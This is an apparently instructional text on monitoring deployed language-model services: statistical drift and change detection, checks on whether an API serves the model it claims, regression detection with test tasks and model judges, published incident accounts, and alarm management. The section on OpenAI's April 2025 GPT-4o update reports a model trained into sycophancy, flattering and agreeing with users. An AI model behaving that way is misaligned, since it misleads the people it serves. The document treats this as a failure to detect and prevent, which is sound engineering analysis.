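Cumulative-sum monitoring (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed for continuous use. It adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose the daily average answer length has a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 10 during the baseline period, and the operator wants to detect a rise of 10 tokens. Each day, the operator subtracts 205 (the baseline mean plus half the rise) from the new average and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, the operator resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 40.

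| Day | Average length | Minus 205 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 196 | −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 212 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 208 | +3 | 10 |
| 5 | 215 | +10 | 20 |
| 6 | 209 | +4 | 24 |
| 7 | 217 | +12 | 36 |
| 8 | 213 | +8 | 44 |

The alarm sounded on day 8, although no single day was more than two standard deviations from the baseline. The running total on day *t* is *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 205), where *x*ₜ is that day's value.

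Two averages measure how well such a rule works. The average run length is the time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, the rule above gives a false alarm about every 336 days and detects a rise of 10 tokens in about eight days. Raising the limit from 40 to 50 increases the average run length to about 930 days and the detection delay to about ten. A rule that tests each day separately, with the same average run length of 930 days, would take about 52 days on average to detect the same rise. Real traffic has weekly cycles, so an operator should remove those first, for example by comparing Mondays with Mondays.

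### Alarms for harmful shifts only

CUSUM will flag longer answers even if users like them. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on harm, which they measure as a rise in the error rate or another score that the operator chooses. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled baseline data and calculate an upper bound *U*, which the true rate probably does not exceed.
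2. Choose a tolerance *ε*, the rise that the operator is willing to accept.
3. As correct answers for live requests arrive, keep updating a lower bound *L* on the live error rate.
4. Sound the alarm as soon as *L* is greater than *U* + *ε*.

The lower bound is a confidence sequence, meaning that it holds at every moment at once. The operator can check it after each new result, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance. In tests with distorted digits, random zigzags and other kinds of damage often had little effect on the network, but moving the digit within the frame, which looks to a person like the least harmful change, consistently triggered the alarm.

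The guarantee makes the method conservative. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled baseline cases, uncertainty about the baseline raised the alarm threshold by about 2.5 percentage points. With that margin, a measured baseline error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the live error rate is demonstrably above 17.5%. The live rate is also an average over all answers since monitoring began. If 9,000 answers with 10% errors precede 1,000 answers with 40% errors, the average is only 13%, which is below the threshold.

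Starting a new test at every step, and raising the alarm when any of the tests does, removes this dilution, but false alarms will eventually happen. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most *δ*, the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average time between false alarms is at least 1/*δ* steps. With *δ* at 1%, that is at least 100 days on average if each step is a daily batch, but it could be as little as 100 answers if each step is a single answer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related technique to the same problem and shows that the detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

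These methods need correct answers for at least some live requests, though they may come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the limit on false alarms and aims to shorten the delay. But no statistical method can raise an alarm about the airline's new fee until someone supplies a few current answers to check against. Getting such judgements at reasonable cost is a matter of quality scoring.

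### What to track in a language model

A language model's output is free text, but software can extract simple features from it and apply the tests above.

| Feature | Suitable comparison | Possible reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Length | KS test or CUSUM | Edited prompt, truncated answers, longer questions |
| Language | Share of answers in a language or script the user did not use | Sampling fault, new group of users |
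| Refusals | CUSUM on the share refused, by kind of request | Changed filter, wave of misuse |
| Tool choice | PSI or chi-squared test on calls per tool | Edited tool description, tool that keeps failing |
| Token probabilities | Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | New weights or hardware, unfamiliar inputs |

The stray Thai characters in Anthropic's English answers would hardly have changed the average answer length, but counting characters from unexpected scripts could have revealed them. No single feature is enough to detect every fault, and monitoring each additional feature produces more false alarms.

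The main difficulty is that outputs also change when users' requests change. If refusals double, the filter may be faulty, or more people may be asking for things the assistant should refuse. Comparing outputs for similar requests over time helps distinguish these causes. Sending the system a fixed set of questions at regular intervals also helps, because any lasting change in the answers must then come from the system.

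The operator's own work also causes shifts. Rao and colleagues report that one attendee at NIST's workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. Every release changes the outputs, so the old baseline no longer applies. But an operator who sets a new baseline after each one could miss a slow decline over ten releases. Keeping one old baseline for occasional comparison helps catch such a decline and takes little effort.

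### Is the API still serving the same model?

Many companies build products on a model they access through a provider's programming interface (API). The provider may update the model, compress it to save money or send some requests to a cheaper one without changing the model's name. Customers cannot inspect the model, but they can check for such changes by sending it a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with earlier ones or with those from a copy they trust.

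In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem. They have both systems continue the same 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and compare the results using MMD. They measure the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. In half of the settings they simulated, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at least 77% of the time. It was much less likely to detect a model that ran with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, a common and usually minor change made to save memory.

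In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference did not always mean worse answers, though. On programming problems, the size of the difference in output explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the endpoints and the original models.

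A one-dollar audit becomes expensive if a customer runs it every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and requesting one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them for each token over several requests. It then computes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages across tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.25 to −0.30 and another's from −1.70 to −1.55, the result is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. As with MMD, random shuffling shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

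To compare methods, the group made 290 altered versions of five small models, many with tiny changes such as a single step of further training. The score below is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
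| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The group then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them confirmed. Of these, 34 were in models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier cases, and two others declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Because the group could not confirm changes, it set a very strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so it probably missed smaller changes. It suggests CUSUM as a possible improvement.

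Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a test that needs only the output text. It uses inputs for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, even a very small change to the model can then alter which token it chooses, whereas a model with one clearly preferred token would keep choosing it. The test makes use of the same near-ties that cause identical requests to get different answers on a busy server.

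The method finds these inputs by sending many random inputs three times each and keeping those that do not always return the same first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial endpoints. Later checks compare which tokens the kept inputs return. The test performed about as well as methods that use log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

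Customers who buy access through a reseller also worry about whether they ever received the model they paid for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt the model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, since models differ in how often they pick each option. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the reseller's picks it in 20 of 50. The pooled rate is 59%, so if the two models were the same, we would expect about 29.5 of the reseller's 50 replies to be 7. The chi-squared test squares the gap between each actual and expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is 7.9, and identical models would exceed that by chance in about one test in 200.

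The full audit asks each of five such questions 50 times and combines the five probabilities so that four uninformative questions don't mask one very informative one. Across 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it generally distinguished genuine models from substitutes, even within one model family. For the four models whose costs the team calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

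A reseller or a faulty router may send only some requests to the wrong model. If the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of replies, the substitute in 20% and the service under test in 50%, then about a quarter of requests are going to the substitute. Miao and colleagues estimate this share from all five questions together, and in simulations the estimate improved as the number of requests grew. They assume the share is the same for every kind of request, but a reseller that recognises the test questions could answer those with the genuine model and everything else with the cheaper substitute.

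A model can fail the test without having been swapped. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes to settings could make a genuine model fail, and a hidden system prompt or search tool could do the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers that used Model Equality Testing as a second check, warns that a pass does not certify a service either, because the test covers only the samples it compares. For a customer whose product depends on the model, the practical response to a failed test is to rerun the product's own quality checks before deciding whether to complain, switch provider or carry on.

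## Noticing that answers have got worse

A quality regression is a decline in the quality of a system's answers, with or without a technical error. Operators of a live service usually learn the correct answers late or never, so they rely on substitutes: test tasks with known answers, grades from another model, users' later behaviour, users' complaints and the model's own confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have described three episodes from 2025 and 2026 in detail, and in all three the problem came to light mainly through users.

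### Test tasks on the live service

The most direct substitute is a fixed set of tasks whose answers software can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or answering a question about a price. The operator regularly sends these tasks through the same router, system prompt, documents and filters as customers' requests, and tracks the share completed correctly. A question about the airline's change fee would reveal the outdated documents, provided someone had updated the expected answer when the fee rose.

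The number of tasks determines how small a fall the operator can detect. By convention, a test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a chosen size (its power). If the success rate goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of tasks needed on each side of the comparison is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

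where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this gives 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks before the change and 2,900 after it. Now suppose a fault ruins 0.8% of requests. The success rate moves only from 80% to 79.36%, and detecting that takes about 62,000 tasks on each side. A team that runs 50 tasks a day has no hope of seeing either, since chance alone moves its daily score by up to 11 points in each direction.

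Using the same tasks in both runs helps, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking only at tasks whose result flipped between the two runs. If nothing has changed, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a failure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks flip, 62 for the worse and 38 for the better. Chance alone would produce 62 or more flips for the worse only about 1% of the time, so this is good evidence of a regression. The overall score falls by 2.4 points, and a test that treated the two runs as using separate sets of tasks would put the probability of chance producing a fall that large at about 9%.

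| True fall | Different tasks on each side | Same tasks, 10% of which flip |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 | about 870 |
| 80% to 79.36% | about 62,000 | about 19,000 |

With this test, Kübler's group could attribute a measured drop of 0.3% to a real change in the model. The group also cut a large question set by almost half by removing questions that were unlikely to flip, since those add computation without helping to detect a regression. The benefit of using the same tasks depends on how consistent the system is from run to run. If every task independently succeeded 80% of the time on each run, 32% of tasks would flip by chance, and using the same tasks would not help. Agents that take a different route on every run may come close to this case.

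Even the smaller numbers are expensive when each task takes an agent a long time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that the cost of repeated task evaluations limits how many models and providers anyone can cover. One sensible arrangement is to send cheap probes every hour to detect changes, and to run the full task set after each release or whenever a probe raises an alarm.

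### Splitting the results

A drop in quality that is tiny overall can be severe for a few users. Suppose one group of servers handles 0.8% of requests and succeeds on 60% of tasks, while the rest succeed on 80%. The overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. An operator testing the service as a whole would need nearly a million tasks on each side of the comparison to detect this. They would need only about 80 on each side if they sent test tasks directly to the faulty servers and compared the results with those from healthy ones.

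Operators should therefore label every result with the server type, the versions of the model, prompt and software, and the user group, then split the results by label and compare them. With 40 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of tasks needed from 80 to about 165, which is still far below a million. This method works only if operators have recorded the label that separates the affected results from the rest.

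OpenAI took this approach in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace each complaint to the exact hardware involved. The team also ran evaluations on every type of hardware and built models relating hourly user retention to the server cluster, software version, time of day and other features. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and they removed it. They also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown a problem.

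The team found no single large fault. Part of the apparent decline came from an increase in long sessions. In these, the software summarised the conversation and started again from the summary, and quality fell with each summary. Comparing sessions with the same number of summaries separates this effect from a change in the model.

### Grades from another model

Many requests have no single correct answer, so operators often ask a second language model to grade the results. This judge receives the question, one or two answers and some criteria, then either scores the single answer or picks the better of the two. It is cheap enough to grade far more answers than people could, but it has biases.

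In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured several biases by asking five models to judge pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In the table, +1 means the judge always chose the answer with the named feature, −1 means it always chose the other, and 0 means no preference.

| Feature | The two answers | Scores of the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Same content, with headings and bullet points or in plain prose | +0.10 to +0.76 |
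| Length | An answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| First position | Two identical answers | At most 0.04 in size |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. This suggests that easier reading doesn't fully explain the judges' preference for formatted answers.

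By contrast, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts position bias at 5–15% and lists a 10–25% preference for answers from the judge's own model family. Soumik found almost no position bias and attributes this to better training. The five judges in that experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so an operator should repeat the measurements on the judge it uses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also reports a bias towards a confident, authoritative tone, which is particularly unhelpful in monitoring because the operator needs to catch answers that are confident but wrong.

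When the same judge grades this week's answers and last week's, a constant bias has little effect on the comparison. But if the judge favours a feature such as bullet points and a new release uses more of them, the score may go up while the answers get worse. Replacing the judge also changes the scores, so the operator should have the new judge regrade a sample of old answers.

Some of the bias can be removed. In Soumik's best method, the judge reasoned through a list of criteria and repeated the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and the result was recorded as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. This raised one inexpensive model's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 points to 71%, the highest of any combination tested. Szymanski and colleagues (2025), cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), found that judges agreed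 with experts on specialist questions only about two thirds of the time.

### Correcting the judge's score

An imperfect judge also makes a regression look smaller than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). When 80% of answers are correct, this judge accepts 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78%. When only 77% are correct, it accepts 76.2%. A real fall of 3 points therefore appears as a fall of 1.8, and detecting it takes about 8,500 judged answers on each side of the comparison instead of 2,900.

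If the operator knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula recovers the true share of correct answers:

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second week, this gives (0.762 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.77. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in that sample, the corrected result in this example is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, however many more answers the judge grades.

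It may therefore be cheaper to have people check live answers directly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 combinations of a judge and the model it judged on a large set of multiple-choice questions. Only 6 reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision, and none did on a second set, which included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it required four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers. A judge can have high accuracy even if it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepted every answer from a model with 80% accuracy would be right 80% of the time but would never detect that the model had got worse.

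Those results concern the true level of quality, but monitoring is mostly about change. If the judge's error rates stay the same, part of its error cancels out when the operator compares two weeks. The real change is then the judged change divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3 points. A judge can therefore detect a decline reasonably well even if it measures the level badly. Operators can find out whether the error rates have changed by having people regularly check a few judged answers.

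### What users do and what they report

An operator can judge answers by what users do next. The maker of the code editor Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of its agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain that a low rate suggests users had to correct the code or ask the agent to fix it. The airline could similarly count how many travellers phone a human agent within a day of using the assistant. These measures reflect real use, but the operator has to wait for them, and people also delete code when their plans change.

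A quicker method is to read the user's next message. Cursor has a language model classify replies, since someone who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied and someone who pastes in an error report is not. According to an account from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, a team whose product generates code found that scores of user intent had a 67% correlation with whether people were still using the product 30 days later, compared with 34% for satisfaction surveys. However, whether people keep using a product is only loosely related to whether its answers are correct, and flattery may also keep them using it.

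Complaints and thumbs-down ratings take the operator little effort to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But they are hard to interpret, because complaints also increase when the number of users grows, after a launch, and when other people are complaining online, while most satisfied users stay silent. The operator should at least divide the number of complaints by usage, split them by version and server, and keep enough detail to find the request behind each one.

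### Estimates from the model's confidence

A model can state how confident it is in each answer, and answers with higher stated confidence tend to be right more often. But the stated confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy. On the harder set of questions that Choi and colleagues used, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by nearly 60 percentage points.

The model's confidence is more useful for deciding which answers people should check. The operator sorts answers into confidence bands, has people grade a random sample from each, and weights each band's accuracy by its share of traffic. If 90% of answers fall in a high-confidence band where 85% are correct, and 10% in a low-confidence band where 40% are correct, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%. Checking only low-confidence answers would give an estimate of 40% and miss the mistakes in the high-confidence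 band.

In simulations with GPT-5.5, Choi's team estimated the model's accuracy from 200 human labels. Sampling from each confidence band in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. Sampling equally from every band gave an error of 4.6 points, because it used too many labels on bands with few answers. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so using confidence reduces the error only slightly.

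Some methods estimate accuracy without new labels. One reweights old graded answers to match the current mix of requests, as in the earlier calculation with baggage and refund questions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume the correct answer to a given input has not changed. Methods that assume this would not detect a problem after the airline raised its fee. A model's confidence also becomes less reliable when the inputs shift, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), and agreement between models can rise even while they are consistently wrong. It is therefore reasonable to use an estimate made without labels to prompt a human check, but not to justify skipping one.

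### Claude in August and September 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's serving software overlapped in the summer of 2025. On 5 August, the router began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens of input. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

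The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, later messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

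The two other faults began while this was going on. A misconfiguration on 25 August put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. According to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours.

The last fault followed an attempt to fix an older one. Anthropic's software calculated token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (which translates code for the chips) converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes left out of the selection. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they released what they thought was a proper repair and removed the workaround,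 which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, this shortcut returned completely wrong results. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, as the reports became more frequent and persistent. Reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it had resolved two problems, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them.

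Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, making spot checks and releasing changes to a small canary group first. It says the evaluations did not capture what users were experiencing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem was also hard to detect because only a small share of requests was misrouted. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if misrouting cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would have fallen by only 3.2 points even in the worst hour. Detecting that drop would have required about 2,600 test tasks on each side of the comparison within the hour. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as at first, it would have required the million tasks calculated earlier.

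Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. They never reproduced the sampling fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, withdrew the other two changes between 2 and 12 September, and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. Continuous evaluation would help most if it covered each type of server separately,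 since averaging over the whole service would still have diluted the effect of the routing fault.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Six months later, complaints about Claude Code resulted instead from three changes Anthropic had made to the product around the models. The models and the servers running them were working properly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

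On 26 March, engineers made a change meant to speed up resuming idle sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the software from reusing stored input, which probably explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too fast.

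This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that starts a new session for every task would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding the bug in most staff sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

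On 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations on versions of the prompt with individual lines removed, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed that the added line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. If that drop was three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, a test with a few hundred tasks would probably have missed it.

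Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", because each change affected different users on a different schedule. At first, neither Anthropic's own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 stored session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms fit the causes it identified. An operator could check daily how often an agent reads before it edits, because this doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

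Anthropic said more of its staff would use the same build of Claude Code as the public. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the system prompt changes, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. It will gradually introduce any changes that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period. It also improved its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted the reasoning when engineers gave it the faulty code and the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

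### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained the model to behave in a way that turned out to be bad for users, even though the update had no technical fault.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several signals already used in training. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

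The A/B test before launch also used thumbs ratings, along with usage patterns and users' choices between pairs of answers. It therefore relied partly on a measure that training had just pushed up, which made it poorly suited to detecting the side effects. An operator who trains on a signal needs a different measure to check the result.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process. The company later said it was wrong to launch despite the expert testers' doubts.

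Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

### How long each regression lasted

The table shows the number of days from the start of each fault to the first main corrective step. The companies have not published exact detection dates for most of the faults.

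| Fault | Began | First main correction | Days | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Prompt change, 27 April | 3 | Early usage and user feedback |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 5 August 2025 | Routing fix, 4 September | 30 | Growing number of user reports |
| Stray characters, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | Rollback, 2 September | 8 | Investigation prompted by users |
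| Lost tokens, Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | Rollback, 4 September | 9 | Investigation prompted by users |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Reversal, 7 April | 34 | User feedback |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Software fix, 10 April | 15 | User reports |
| Length limits | 16 April 2026 | Removal, 20 April | 4 | Broader evaluation with ablation |

OpenAI was quick, probably because the update reached ChatGPT's users within two days and changed the model's manner in a way anyone could recognise. The misrouting at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and later became hard to separate from two other faults. The four days for the length limits overstates how quickly such a fault would normally be noticed, since engineers were already investigating complaints about the other changes when they introduced the limits.

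These cases overstate how well complaints work, because companies mainly publish long accounts of regressions that users noticed. They would rarely publish one about a fault that an evaluation caught before release, and they can't publish one about a fault that nobody noticed. Complaints also depend on someone reading the answers. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that drops in quality in automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". An operator whose agents mostly work unattended will hear less from users, so it needs to rely more on test tasks, split results and delayed outcomes such as the Keep Rate.

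## Getting an alarm acted on

Checks on speed, shifts and quality can only raise alarms. Someone then has to read each alarm, decide what it means and respond. A large service can produce far more alarms than its staff can handle. If a monitor checks 10 million requests a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Reading them at three minutes each would take 500 hours, a full day's work for more than 60 people.

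Nearly everything the reviewers read would be harmless. Suppose 100 of the 10 million requests involve a real fault and the monitor catches 90 of them. The reviewers would get about 10,090 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 would be real. People who keep finding nothing tend to look less carefully, so they may well dismiss some of the 90 real ones.

To bring false alarms down to one every ten minutes, or 144 a day, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 70,000, which is hard to achieve when checking free text. A more practical arrangement uses a monitor that is cheap to run to read everything, and a slower, more capable one to read only what the first has flagged. If the second dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 200 false alarms and 81 real ones. The second monitor helps much less if it misjudges the same harmless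 requests as the first, which is likely when both are similar language models. It also cannot catch the ten faults that the first one missed.

AI developers have already moved towards automated review because of the volume of data. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told the US Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

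### Alarm floods in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants faced the same problem decades earlier. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later an explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. It concluded that there were too many alarms, which were poorly prioritised, that the control-room displays did not help the operators understand what was happening, and that the operators had too little training for a long emergency.

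Two documents now guide alarm design in such plants. *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, is from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association and is in its fourth edition. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. ABB, which makes control systems, dates the first version of EEMUA 191 to 1999 and that of ISA-18.2 to 2009.

Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm, which covers a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". If nobody needs to respond, the signal belongs on a chart or in a log. By this standard, many alerts that software teams receive are not alarms. For example, a message that the assistant's answers have become 3% longer usually requires no action that day.

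EEMUA recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes for each operator. HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, compares the recommendations with actual figures:

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
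| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% | 25%, 40%, 35% |

How alarms are prioritized matters as much as how many there are. At the recommended levels, an operator gets about seven high-priority alarms a day. With the oil and gas figures, the operator gets 420, or one every three and a half minutes, and can no longer use the "high priority" label to decide what to deal with first.

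An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The two Milford Haven operators were getting alarms at 25 times that rate. In the same example, the flood ends once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Having separate limits for the start and end stops the flood status from switching on and off when the rate hovers around one of them. A monitor of an AI system can also use two limits, for instance by raising an alarm when refusals pass 6% and clearing it only when they fall below 4%.

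Plant operators and engineers who monitor AI agents both have limited attention, but their jobs differ in two ways. A plant operator sits at a console all shift and often knows in advance how to respond to an alarm, such as by closing a particular valve. An engineer responding to a strange agent run may be asleep when the alarm sounds, and must then read dozens of steps to work out what happened. One alarm every ten minutes would be far too many for that engineer.

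### Grouping, severity and ownership

One fault can raise thousands of alarms. If an update to a filter makes it block ordinary baggage questions, the airline's engineers should see one alarm with a count of 3,000, the filter's version number and a few examples. Software can do this by grouping alarms that share a version, server, customer, tool or agent run. Grouping can hide a serious alarm among trivial ones, so each group should take the severity of its most serious alarm and alert the engineers again if it grows quickly.

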